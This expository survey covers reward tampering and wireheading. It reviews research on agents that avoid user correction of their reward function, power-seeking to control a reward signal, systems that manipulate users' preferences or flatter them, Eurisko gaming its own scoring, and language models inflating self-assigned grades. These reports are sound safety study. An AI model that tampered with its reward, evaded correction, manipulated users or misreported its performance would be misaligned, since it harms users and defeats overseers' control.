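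### Letting people correct the reward function

The realistic agent's resistance to correction is a serious defect because designers often get a reward function wrong the first time. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna studied this problem with causal diagrams, in which an arrow means that one thing can affect another. An agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from the agent's actions to the reward it is maximising. Designers can therefore remove the reason by removing every such path. If a path remains, the agent may or may not have a reason to tamper.

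Their example is a version of the grid with rocks and diamonds, where an agent can stand on a setting to flip it. The settings start out wrong, so each rock earns a point and each diamond loses one. A user restores the intended settings whenever the agent passes. The agent can therefore tamper by standing on the settings or by keeping away from the user.

One solution, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, is current-reward-function optimisation. At step k, the agent chooses its actions to maximise

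R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

where each S is a predicted state of the world and Θₖ stands for the settings in force now. An ordinary reward maximiser would score each future state by whatever settings were in force at that time, so it could gain by changing them. With this formula, flipping a setting does not make any future state score higher.

But new settings would still change what the agent does later, and designers must choose whether the agent should take this into account. "TI-considering" agents plan around such changes, while "TI-ignoring" agents plan as though they would always follow their present settings. TI stands for time-inconsistency, which here means abandoning earlier plans because the settings have changed. Suppose the grid holds two diamonds and eight rocks, and the shortest route to them passes the user.

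| Agent | What it does | Score on the settings in force at the end | Score the designers intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | Sets both settings to +1 and delivers everything | 10 | −6 |
| TI-considering | Avoids the user and delivers the rocks | 8 | −8 |
| TI-ignoring | Passes the user and delivers the diamonds | 2 | 2 |

The TI-considering agent is the realistic agent under a new name. It never changes a setting itself, but it still tampers, because it avoids the user and so keeps the wrong settings in place. By the designers' standard it does even worse than the ordinary reward maximiser. The TI-ignoring agent does not seek correction, but has no reason to avoid it. It is a little like Frankfurt's wanton, since it acts on its present want and does not care which want it acts on next. Nor would it care if a stranger or an accident changed the settings. Everitt, Hutter,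 Kumar and Krakovna conclude that the choice between the two agents depends on whether it is more important to protect the reward function from accidents or to let users change it.

Designers may also make this choice without noticing. Some versions of SARSA, a standard learning algorithm that accounts for what the agent will actually do next, may produce TI-considering agents. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will always make the best choice later, may produce TI-ignoring ones.

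The analysis of the TI-considering agent depends on three assumptions:

- The reward function affects nothing except through the agent's own choices. This fails if other agents can inspect it, because the agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- The reward function contains no information about how the world works. This fails if the user's reaction to a change would tell the agent something useful.
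- Rewards depend on the state of the world and not on which reward function the agent will have. This excludes meta-wants, just as the theorem about realistic agents does.

The result for TI-ignoring agents does not need the second assumption.

Another approach makes the agent try to find out which reward function its designers intend. In the grid, such an agent goes to the user as soon as it can, if it trusts the user's corrections. It may become so eager for information that it forcefully interrogates the user. It also needs correct assumptions about how people's instructions relate to their wishes, or it may dismiss a genuine correction as a mistake. A variant does not need these assumptions, because it uses the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed some safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. But this agent may ignore a correction that the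 user would not have made in that imagined case.

None of these methods stops an agent from feeding false inputs to a correct reward function. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its satellite receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, and then stop driving. Everitt and his co-authors adapt Hibbard's solution, in which the reward depends on what the agent believes about the world. The reward function must then read those beliefs correctly. If one version of an agent lists two possibilities with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and an updated version lists them in the opposite order, an unchanged reward function will encourage the opposite behaviour.

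### Would a capable agent try to control its reward?

These designs are meant for agents that would otherwise have a motive to tamper with their reward. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) reviews arguments that this motive could be dangerous, because a sufficiently intelligent reinforcement learner would seek power, including power over people, so that it could intervene in how it gets its reward.

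Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne developed the argument in 2022. Suppose people send an agent a high reward whenever they are satisfied with the state of the world. The state of the world and the arrival of the signal explain the agent's past rewards equally well. The agent can test which explanation is right by interfering with the signal. If its reward rises although the world has not improved, it learns that its reward depends on the signal, and it then has a reason to stop people from regaining control of the signal.

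The argument assumes that the agent can form such hypotheses, plans rationally under uncertainty, and can test the hypotheses without giving up much. It also assumes that the agent is not strongly biased towards the explanation its designers intended, since an agent with that bias might never run the test. Critics dispute a more basic assumption, that a trained agent aims at reward at all.

Cohen and colleagues had also proposed a remedy in 2021, an agent that learns from a human mentor and relies on the mentor less and less. Under a formal assumption, which they examined empirically, the agent eventually learns that nothing it does to the outside world will affect its reward, so it has no incentive to change the outside world. This protection works only if designers make sure that the outside world really has no effect on the agent's reward.

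### When the wants belong to someone else

An agent rewarded for satisfying people can earn more reward by changing what satisfies them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks an AI assistant to help her eat well. In training, the assistant learned that soothing people's worries about their health satisfies them more than constantly encouraging good habits. It therefore supports her eating fast food, and Alice ends up satisfied without any change to the assistant's code or sensors.

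In one formal model, a system can change a person's reward function. For example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. He rates the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. His ratings total −100 after one conspiracy theory, 0 after two and 100 after three, while doing nothing is worth 0. A system that maximizes the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. No policy is best by the standards of both the original and the converted Bob, because the original would object to being converted and the converted Bob would object if the system stopped showing him conspiracy theories.

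Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people with two possible reward functions, where the system can irreversibly change one to the other. A system that maximizes the sum of ratings as people give them will cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and the best long-run average rating is higher after the change than without it. This is the same comparison as between a task with a reward of 0.6 and a wire with a reward of 1.

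Making the system short-sighted would protect Bob, but it does not solve the problem in general. Clickbait gets an immediate response and only later erodes people's trust in the recommendations. A system that looks further ahead can account for that loss, which is one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a system could have when a person's wants may change:

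| What the system maximises | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's ratings at each moment | It gains by making people easier to please |
| The person's final rating of everything that happened | Any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
| The ratings the person would give at the start | It can lock in present wants, even unhealthy ones |
| The ratings the person would have given without the system | It gives up on helping people to improve their wants any further |
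| Ratings at each moment, but without changing how wants develop | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| The rating of the present step only | It is less capable, and can still choose clickbait |
| The ratings of one privileged set of wants | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| Only what every possible set of wants rates at least as highly as inaction | In many cases, only inaction qualifies |

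Optimising for a person's initial wants can also make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example of Parfit's in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition keeps encouraging him to write, while he rates every step at −10.

A system that maximised Ruth's final rating would recommend the implant, while one that used her initial wants would refuse it. The last objective in the table would also rule it out, since the Ruth who wants to be a carpenter rates it below doing nothing. That objective could allow treatment for Nora, the depressed patient, if every version of her preferred treatment to none. But Nora's main reason for treatment is that she wants to want things again, and the model can represent such a meta-want only indirectly, because its reward functions rate states and actions, not changes from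 one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues name this as a limitation.

They also point out that the mathematics cannot always show which influence is acceptable. If we replace Bob's conspiracy theories with music lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, the numbers stay the same, but many parents would approve of the influence. We can tell the cases apart only by using information that the model leaves out.

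Some evidence suggests that existing systems have incentives of this kind. People usually train language models by rating answers after reading them. This resembles maximising a final rating, and Carroll and colleagues think it may help explain why models flatter users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating people, but it finds only limited evidence about how much more manipulative AI systems will become.

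Users' behaviour is an unreliable guide to how much a system has changed them. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) observes that when people keep choosing something, their choices may reflect an existing preference, the effect of earlier exposure, or both. For example, a user's next request to an AI assistant may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a risk of "preference laundering", in which a personalised system gradually leads users to adopt its objectives as their own wishes and then appears to serve those wishes. To detect this, researchers would need to find out what users would have wanted without the system, for instance by randomly assigning some people to go without it.

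Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on Carroll and colleagues' model but reject the most cautious objective because they think it would often recommend doing nothing. They regard influence on people's preferences as natural and unavoidable. They propose a system that tries to improve a person's well-being within limits on how it may change the person. They call these limits "meta-preferences", but designers would impose them on the system, while Ruth's meta-wants are her own.

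They state two of the limits formally. *Inner coherence* restricts conflict between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. If D measures the conflict at each step, the discounted total must stay below a tolerance ε:

D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … ≤ ε

*Reflective endorsement* restricts how much the person would regret what happened, judged by the preferences they have at the end.

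Both limits would help Alice if she later regretted the fast food. But Ruth's implant could easily satisfy them, since her desires do not conflict and she has no regrets while the current is on. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit manipulation and keep people's beliefs accurate. Requiring accurate beliefs would not exclude the implant, because Ruth knows exactly what the surgeon will do. The limit on manipulation would have to exclude it, and designers could not write that limit without deciding which ways of changing a person's wants are legitimate.

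## Why a learner may never want the reward itself, and how people avoid the wire

In these models, a theorist specifies the agents' goals. People and trained programs learn what to want, and it is not obvious that learning from reward makes them want reward. Ruth's brain has rewarded her all her life, but she wants to be a carpenter and to see her brother well.

### Being shaped by reward and aiming at it

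A dog that gets a biscuit for sitting will sit more often, whether or not it sits to get the biscuit. A reward can shape behavior without being its aim. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that learning from feedback and choosing actions separate when a program's training ends, because the program still chooses actions but feedback no longer changes it. People never stop learning, so both processes happen at once in them and are easy to confuse.

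Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, shows how reward can create a want for something else. The learner keeps an estimate, V, of how much reward will follow each situation. When it moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives a reward r, it corrects its earlier estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The part in brackets measures how much better or worse things went than the learner expected, and α sets how far one surprise moves the estimate. Credit assignment means working out which earlier situations deserve credit for a reward.

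Suppose a robot sees some trash, picks it up, carries it to the bin and drops it in. A person then presses a button that gives the robot a reward of 1. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1, and let every estimate start at 0.

| After | Seeing the trash | Holding the trash | Standing at the bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Run 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Run 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

On the first run, only the situation just before the reward gains value. On the second, holding the trash gains value because it leads to the bin, which the robot now rates at 0.5. Value keeps spreading backwards until all three estimates approach 1. If there is also a wire in a cupboard that gives a reward of 10, the robot's estimate for the wire is 0 and stays at 0 until the robot tries it. The robot therefore walks past the cupboard and collects a reward of 1 instead.

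### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argued that trained agents will probably not care mainly about reward. Turner gives the example of a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as "it'll be fun to see my friends" or "the pizza shop is nearby". None of these thoughts is about reward. If the person had been thinking about how much the pizza would stimulate their reward circuitry, the brain would have strengthened that thought, and Turner accepts that someone could become a wirehead this way. But reward can strengthen such a thought only if the learner is already having it.

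Turner then imagines a trash-collecting robot that comes to understand its reward button. It can predict that pressing the button would make it more inclined to press again. But its training has strengthened thoughts about trash, so it has no reason to want that inclination, and it has a reason to avoid it, because it would put away less trash if it cared about the button. Turner's colleague Quintin Pope remarked that the robot might still take control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values, so people could lose control of the robot even if it had no interest in reward.

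Turner argues that training can select for agents that get a lot of reward without producing agents that want it. Evolution selected for creatures that spread their genes, but few people care about spreading theirs. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the robot gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours robots that seek reward, robots that seek the goal and robots that seek red things.

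This answer is less convincing when the training is varied. If a program learns to solve mazes, write sonnets and fix software, the three tasks share no red object, but a grader scores all of them. Turner concedes that a broad range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward for this reason, though it would also strengthen an interest in the tasks. Turner also had not yet analysed programs that begin as language models. A model trained on text about reinforcement learning has a concept of reward before it receives any, so it may already have the thoughts that the robot lacks, and training could strengthen them. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens in practice.

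People provide some evidence both for and against the idea that a learner comes to want reward itself. Turner thinks most people would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure, so they care about pleasure to some extent. But few organise their lives around it. This is compatible with Turner's view, since Turner concludes only that reward will not be a trained agent's *main* goal.

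### Why a planner can understand the wire and refuse it

Turner's essay is mostly about methods that adjust a program's tendencies directly. Steven Byrnes's earlier *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* discusses learners that build a model of the world and plan with it, as Byrnes thinks people do. Byrnes describes such a learner as an agent with desires and "a little demon" that edits them. The agent makes plans to get what it currently desires. The demon compares how much the agent desired something with how much reward it brought, and adjusts the desire to reduce the difference. If the agent gave an outcome 10 points and the reward was −5, the demon lowers the score. But the demon doesn't understand the world, so it adjusts the desirability of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time.

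The agent can know things about reward that have no effect on its desires. Ruth knows that heroin would feel wonderful, but she learned this from other people, and reading every book on the subject wouldn't make her an addict. Her demon has never had a reward from heroin to compare with her desire for it. She judges the plan of taking heroin by the desires she has, such as her wish to be useful to her brother, and it looks terrible.

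Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, a desire for more reward if other things are equal, from a strong one, which leaves the agent caring about nothing else. Some features of learning hinder even the weak drive. Credit tends to go to whatever slightly precedes a reward, and the reward signal itself arrives a little too late to receive it. Desires learned early also have an advantage. A child learns that candy predicts certain rewards, and later learns that certain brain signals predict them too. Because the child already expects the rewards by then, they bring no surprise, and credit assignment does nothing to make the brain signals attractive. Sometimes, though, an agent will be thinking about reward when an unexpected one arrives, and it may then come to desire reward for its own sake. Byrnes expects a weak drive to be more common than a strong one.

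An agent that understands the demon can also have desires about what the demon does. Byrnes would not mind if he came to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if he gradually stopped loving his children. These meta-wants do not protect every want equally. Most of us would accept a surgeon's offer to change our taste in ice cream more readily than the offer made to Ruth.

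None of this shows that Ruth is right to refuse. She loves her brother and not the current partly because she has lived with him and has never tried the current. A hedonist such as Silverstein could say that her refusal only reflects the order in which she happened to learn things. Credit assignment explains why people can sincerely refuse a pleasure they know to be enormous, but the explanation holds whether or not refusing is good for them.

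### What a single trial can do

Not knowing about the wire protects the robot only until it opens the cupboard. After it tries the wire once, its estimate for the wire rises from 0 to 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5. No estimate for putting away trash can exceed 1, so from then on the robot will choose the wire whenever it can.

Many learning programs occasionally act at random to discover better options. If the robot has a 0.1% chance of trying the wire at each step, it has a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 steps. Some theorems guarantee that a learner that explores thoroughly will eventually find the most rewarding way to behave. Turner points out that if these theorems applied to people, everyone would eventually seek out a sufficiently rewarding drug, even one on the other side of the world. Real agents cannot try everything, because some actions would kill them.

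Turner advises keeping the button away from an AI until it can predict what pressing the button would do to it, just as parents should keep cocaine out of a crib. This is sensible, but it relies on the prediction being right. Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), Roman Yampolskiy argues that perfect prediction is impossible. If an agent judges the effects of changing itself correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of getting 100 such decisions all right and less than a 1% chance of getting 500 all right. Yampolskiy adds that a superintelligent machine would make trillions of decisions a second and so would err almost immediately. That goes too far, since few of those decisions would be about changing its own goals, and it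 could check those more carefully. But the objection applies well to a person who swallows an unfamiliar pill at a party.

### Evolution and self-knowledge

Brian Tomasik (2014) tentatively argued that wireheading may be rare because agents are either too stupid to know how to do it or clever enough to see that it would defeat their present goals. Evolution has also helped prevent it. If a rewarding drug is common where a species lives, the animals that find it less rewarding will leave more offspring. Boredom stops an animal from exploiting one source of reward until it dies of thirst. Animals also cannot reward themselves with false beliefs at will, because their brains have no wiring for rewriting beliefs directly, so an animal running from a predator cannot make itself believe that it is safe.

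Evolution also gave many animals reasons to care about others. Tomasik represents a parent's goals as

U = 1 × own happiness + 0.5 × first child's happiness + 0.5 × second child's happiness

Suppose a parent chooses whichever option gives the higher total of their own happiness and their child's. At home, the parent's happiness is 6 and the child's is 8, for a total of 14. On the wire, the parent's happiness would be 10, but the neglected child's would fall to 3, for a total of 13, so the parent refuses. If a better wire raised the parent's happiness to 12, the total would be 15 and the parent would accept. Caring about other people therefore means the wire would have to make a parent happier before they accepted it, but it protects them from every possible wire only if there is a limit on how much their own happiness can count.

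Tomasik's argument also leaves out agents that can find a shortcut but can't foresee how it will harm them. Yampolskiy describes Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s to make discoveries by revising its own rules. Lenat left it running overnight and often found it idle in the morning. It had changed its rules so that making no errors counted as much as making a discovery, and then avoided errors by doing nothing. Lenat solved this by keeping the scoring rules in code that Eurisko could not change. The human brain has a similar barrier, but surgeons and chemists can get past it, and evolution had no opportunity to prepare people for either.

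Intelligence alone may not protect people from the wire. Yampolskiy cites research suggesting that smarter people are more likely to experiment with drugs, and thinks commitment matters more. He considers someone with a cause they would never give up practically immune to the wire, and people who have lost a child or already achieved their great ambition more at risk. His examples of immunity, Gandhi and Mother Teresa, are weak evidence, but the idea fits Byrnes's account, in which an agent compares the wire with what it currently desires. An agent that desires little else has less reason to refuse.

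### How people can keep away from the wire

The simplest precaution is never to try the wire. Because of how credit assignment works, a wire that Ruth has never used cannot have changed her desires. If her life is already good, she loses little by abstaining, though she can never find out whether she was wrong about the wire. This would be a poor rule for Nora, whose depression leaves her few desires to protect and who may need stimulation to recover. The rule also fails when people do not recognise the first step. Portenoy's patient, for example, accepted her electrode as a treatment for pain. In an essay on wireheading as a risk to civilisation, Alexey Turchin and a co-author point out that everyone knows heroin leads to addiction, but people who are prescribed a painkiller have no such warning.

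Ruth could also bind herself in advance. Even if she is sure today that she would refuse the wire, her condition may change, and the appeal of a plan changes with it. Byrnes notes that a plan to eat attracts a hungry person but not a full one. An evening at the wire might appeal to Ruth only when she is exhausted or grieving. Suppose she has a plain wire with a switch, and in the morning she values an evening of carpentry at 6 and an evening of current at 2. By nightfall, craving has raised the current to 10. If she has locked the switch in a box, and the trouble of opening it takes 5 off the current's value, the current is worth only 5 to her and she goes to the workshop. If craving raises the current to 12, it is still worth 7 after the trouble of opening the box, so she breaks the lock.

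Portenoy's patient tried something similar when she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but she had waited until the craving was established, and she gave control to people she could pressure. Her case suggests a person should set limits early and choose someone who will not give in to enforce them, though one case is not enough to tell how often this would work. With the surgeon's implant, Ruth would have to set any restriction before the operation, because afterwards she would not want one.

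Alternatively, other people can control access whether or not the user has asked them to. Turchin and his co-author quote a 1976 study of nearly unlimited access to drugs, in which Johanson and colleagues let rhesus monkeys inject themselves with stimulants for 23 hours a day. Most of those given cocaine or amphetamines died within five days. Three of the five given diethylpropion, a weaker stimulant, survived the whole experiment, which lasted about a month. Electricity would not poison anyone this way, so the experiment is better evidence for restricting drugs than for restricting wires.

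Turchin and his co-author mention a proposal by J. Taylor for a legal maximum on stimulation and for periods when the device switches itself off. The maximum would stop users from turning the current up a little each month, and the breaks would let them reconsider. Taylor also warned that strict rules would create a black market, where surgery would be more dangerous and nobody would enforce the maximum. Another drawback of outside control is that somebody else decides how much pleasure is enough, as doctors do when they limit their patients' stimulators.

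Finally, the wire could deliver current only after a real achievement. Suppose Ruth's device gave her a second of bliss each time her teacher approved a joint she had cut. Value would spread from the bliss back to the careful sawing that preceded it, by the same rule that trained the robot, and she would come to want to do good work. Of the four precautions, only this one uses the wire to strengthen a want she already endorses.

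But people would try to get the reward without the achievement. Yampolskiy notes that students who need high marks may copy or bribe their way to them, and that when schools tied teachers' pay to test results, some teachers helped students cheat. Ruth might cut only easy joints or befriend her teacher. Her new enthusiasm could also fade if the device broke. With α at 0.5, each joint that brought no bliss would halve the value she had learned to put on joinery, unless the work had become rewarding in other ways. Someone also has to choose which achievements count, and the device would make her want a badly chosen achievement as effectively as a well-chosen one.

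### A wire that someone could live with

These precautions treat the wire as a danger. Andrés Gómez Emilsson, in *Wireheading Done Right* (2016), instead asks how people could be happy all the time without losing their motivation or their grip on reality. He distinguishes three kinds of euphoria. Fast euphoria is the excitement of stimulants, exercise or anticipation. Slow euphoria is the relaxation of a massage, a hug or an opioid. Spiritual euphoria comes from a changed sense of life as a whole, as in meditation or a psychedelic experience.

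Gómez Emilsson thinks most attempts at wireheading fail because they pursue one kind of euphoria and ignore the consequences. Drugs lose their effect with repeated use, and withdrawal brings the opposite feeling. Electrodes seem to avoid both problems, but even a perfect source of fast euphoria would reinforce whatever a person was doing at the time. He observes that people on methamphetamine may repeat one pleasant task for tens of hours. They also stop identifying with their future selves, so someone who was saving for retirement in 2059 may care only about the next three to nine hours.

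His solution is to change how the states follow one another. Each kind of euphoria would temporarily weaken itself and make another easier to reach, so that fast euphoria leads to spiritual, spiritual to slow, and slow back to fast. His imaginary couple, Link and Leona, work energetically in the morning, spend the afternoon on strange and creative experiences, and relax completely at night. The cycle reinforces moving from one state to the next, so neither of them craves any single state.

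He bases this partly on his own research into how moods change. Hundreds of thousands of social network users had recorded their moods by choosing from 176 words. Some moods, such as "hopeful" and "relieved", often came between depressed moods and happy ones. People who chose "blessed", "blissful" or "loved" tended to stay happy unusually long. This shows that some moods regularly follow others, but not that engineers could rearrange the sequence or that people would remain sane if they did.

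The design meets some of the objections to Ruth's implant. Her days would be varied and she would go on working. Gómez Emilsson also requires that a wirehead keep an accurate picture of the world, be protected against mind control, and be able to leave any state or loop of thought. If Ruth could step back from the current and reject it, her approval would count as evidence again. But he also wants her never to feel bad, so she might learn that her brother had died and feel only somewhat less wonderful. Her picture of the world would be accurate, but many people would say she no longer cared about him in the way she had wanted to.

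Gómez Emilsson admits that nobody can build this yet and expects the research to cost billions of dollars. Users would have to accept that they cannot have every euphoria at once. He worries more about competition from what he calls "pure replicators", minds that put everything into surviving and reproducing and do not care how their lives feel. Happy people would need to support themselves, which he hopes they could do by discovering valuable states of consciousness and selling the knowledge. That would work only if enough customers still cared how they felt.

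### What a wired society would lose

Yampolskiy instead objects that wireheads stop contributing. He compares them with counterfeiters, who get money without producing anything that money is supposed to measure, and with companies that pay for good reviews instead of improving their products. He calls the result "counterfeit utility". The comparison with counterfeiters is only partly fair, because forged banknotes make other people's money worth less, while Ruth's bliss would not reduce anyone else's. Like a counterfeiter, she would consume without producing, but so does someone who retires early. The objection doesn't apply to Smart's electrode operator, who does a full day's work before he goes home to his electrodes. Yampolskiy himself says that it depends on scarcity, since wireheads would no longer be a drain on anyone if machines could supply almost unlimited wealth.

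Even if machines fed the wireheads, a society could still have too few children or too few people who care what happens to it. Turchin and his co-author argue that mass wireheading could contribute to a society's decline through lower fertility, neglected health and withdrawal from work. If a tenth of women took the wire and had no children, the others would need to average about 2.3 children each, instead of 2.1, to keep the population steady. That would be manageable, but if half did so, the others would need to average 4.2.

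They think the most dangerous technology would be easy to use, seem harmless at first and spread as knowledge, so that nobody could cut off the supply. For example, someone might publish instructions for adjusting an ordinary medical implant. Societies have usually had time to develop customs and laws around a new pleasure, but several might now arrive at once. A basic income could also let people spend their days on cheap stimulation. Tomasik reports a friend's milder worry that junk food, films and video games are already moving society some way towards wireheading.

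Turchin and his co-author consider it very unlikely that wireheading alone would cause human extinction. Most people do not take hard drugs even where they could get them, and competing pleasures make it less likely that everyone would succumb to the same one. Turchin and his co-author are also somewhat reassured that natural selection would favour people who resist, though they doubt it would do so quickly enough. Gómez Emilsson sees this selection as the threat, because the people best able to resist every artificial pleasure might be those who care least about pleasure of any kind.

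## Experiments with small agents that can set their own reward

Because of how credit assignment works, a robot that tries the wire once should keep choosing it. Researchers have begun to test predictions like this by training small programs that can set their own reward. In the two most informative experiments, nearly all the programs given a wire neglected their task, but neglecting it was the best choice under only one of the two rewards.

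### Two early demonstrations

In *AIXIjs*, a maze contains a dispenser of ordinary rewards and a tile that corrupts the agent's sensors. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it searches for the dispenser until the tile is within six steps, then goes straight to the tile. Afterwards it does nothing useful, because every action gives the maximum reward. The agent's model of the maze must already have included the tile's effect, so the demonstration illustrates the theory but does not show that a learning agent would discover the tile for itself.

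Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the video game Snake, in which a snake grows each time it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. They added a "drug" seed that pays more than a healthy one but makes the snake grow by several squares, which leaves less room for later meals. An agent counts as addicted if it takes the drug for the immediate reward even though this lowers its total. If the drug pays k times as much as a healthy seed, addiction is certain when

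(k − 1) ÷ γ > n² − L

where n is the width of the board and L is the snake's starting length. With a board 8 squares wide, a snake of length 4 and a γ of 0.9, the drug would have to pay more than 55 times as much. The strongest drug in the experiment paid 6 times as much, so it did not meet the condition, although Behzadan and colleagues say it did.

Addiction could still have occurred, since the condition is sufficient for it but not necessary. The agents trained with drugs scored worse than agents for which the drug seed was worthless, but they ate drugs and healthy seeds in nearly equal numbers, as a snake would if it went for whichever was closer.

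### Language models that grade themselves

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* starts with a short proof, the dominance lemma, that tampering is sometimes the best policy at every step. Africa and Ting take rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and make three assumptions:

- One action always produces a reward of 1, whatever the state of the world.
- Honest work earns at most r on average, where r is less than 1.
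- The tampering action is always available.

An agent that tampers at every step earns

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − γ)

and no agent could earn more. Suppose instead that it works honestly for one step and then does as well as it possibly can. It earns at most

r + γ ÷ (1 − γ)

The difference between the two is at least 1 − r, which is positive. If honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per step, the agent gives up at least 0.4 each time it works honestly instead of tampering. Tampering takes no preparation here, so this holds however patient the agent is.

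The lemma describes the best policy, which a real learner may never find. To see what learners do, Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. ROUGE, a measure of how closely the wording matches a reference summary, supplied the scores for the summaries. Each training run had 500 rounds, under one of three conditions:

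| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The accuracy of the answer |
| Honest | Yes | The accuracy of the answer |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The prompts for Honest and Selfgrade were the same, so any difference between them comes from giving the model control of its reward.

On summaries, Llama's reward in Selfgrade climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 in Control. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. In Selfgrade, this inflation reached about 0.92 on summaries, compared with about 0.20 on film reviews. A grade that is always close to 1 gives no information about the summary, for the same reason that Ruth's approval gives no information about her implant.

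Grades on summaries were about 0.55 too high even in the Honest condition, where a high grade earned nothing, so control of the reward explains only about 0.37 of the inflation on summaries. Africa and Ting call the rest overconfidence, but the way summaries are scored may account for some of it. Even when trained on true accuracy, Llama scored only about 0.20, presumably because a good summary can use different words from the reference. A model that gave such a summary 0.75 would count as inflating its grade by 0.55. In the other two tasks, where an answer is clearly right or wrong, inflation in the Honest condition was near zero or negative.

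Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right in Selfgrade while inflating its grades, even though accuracy earned no reward. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat good work and inflated grades as two separate sources of reward, but it seems more likely that Mistral could already add single digits and that training didn't remove that ability.

Self-grading does not always end this way. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), a larger model, Qwen3-32B, graded its own answers during training against rubrics, or lists of criteria for a good answer. The model scored up to 0.50 on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult medical questions, compared with 0.446 for a baseline with the same training settings. Models may inflate their grades less when they use specific criteria than when they give a single overall grade, though the two studies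 also used different models and tasks.

### A reward that runs out

In the lemma, tampering yields reward forever. A natural remedy is a reward that fades once the agent has had enough, as food does for an animal that has eaten its fill. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Chase Metoyer tested whether this prevents wireheading.

The main test takes place in a small grid called DoorKey, where an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal pays up to 1, and more for arriving sooner. The agent also has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5, grows slightly at every step and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. The agent's drive, D, is the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it starts at

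D₀ = 3 × 0.5² = 0.75

Each step's extra reward is the amount by which the drive falls. It is negative if the drive rises. Since the drive after one step is also the drive before the next, everything in the middle cancels when we add up an episode of n steps:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (Dₙ₋₁ − Dₙ) = D₀ − Dₙ

The rewards from an agent's needs form a telescoping sum, in which the intermediate terms cancel. The drive cannot fall below zero, so no agent can collect more than 0.75 in total from its needs.

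Metoyer then gave the agent an action that resets all three needs to zero. Using it at the start gives a reward of 0.75. If each need then grows by 1/160 per step, after 16 steps each need is at 0.1 and the drive is 3 × 0.1² = 0.03. The agent loses 0.03 in reward as its needs grow, and a second reset only restores that loss. Its total reward never exceeds 0.75, however many times it resets its needs.

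Solving the task is worth much more. The shortest route typically takes about 17 steps, for a reward of 1 − 0.9 × 17 ÷ 640, or about 0.98. An agent that presses once and then walks to the goal gets nearly all of both rewards, about 1.7 in total. Metoyer checked 200 grid layouts after the experiments. On every layout, and at every growth rate used in training, some way of solving the task earned more than 0.75. With the reset action available, the best plans were to press it once or twice and still reach the goal.

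The agents learned by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and few found such a plan. The task was solved in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, which ends with picking up a ball behind a locked door, 20 of 20 runs succeeded without the reset action and 0 of 20 with it.

After two million steps of training, the failed agents' choices were still close to random, and they did not behave much like addicts. At the slower growth rate, they pressed the reset on 6% to 10% of steps, while an agent choosing at random among the seven actions would press it on 14%. They usually picked up the key but seldom opened the door. Even so, when Metoyer replayed the trained agents, they collected 93% to 96% of the available relief.

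The agents had rarely learned the task. In 79 of the 80 runs, the agent reached the goal at least once, but 77 of those runs later failed, and only 7 of the 77 had shown real progress before declining. Metoyer proposes an explanation that the experiments did not test: an agent acting at random presses the reset so often that its needs never build up. It already gets nearly all the relief it could, and the frequent small rewards from pressing obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal.

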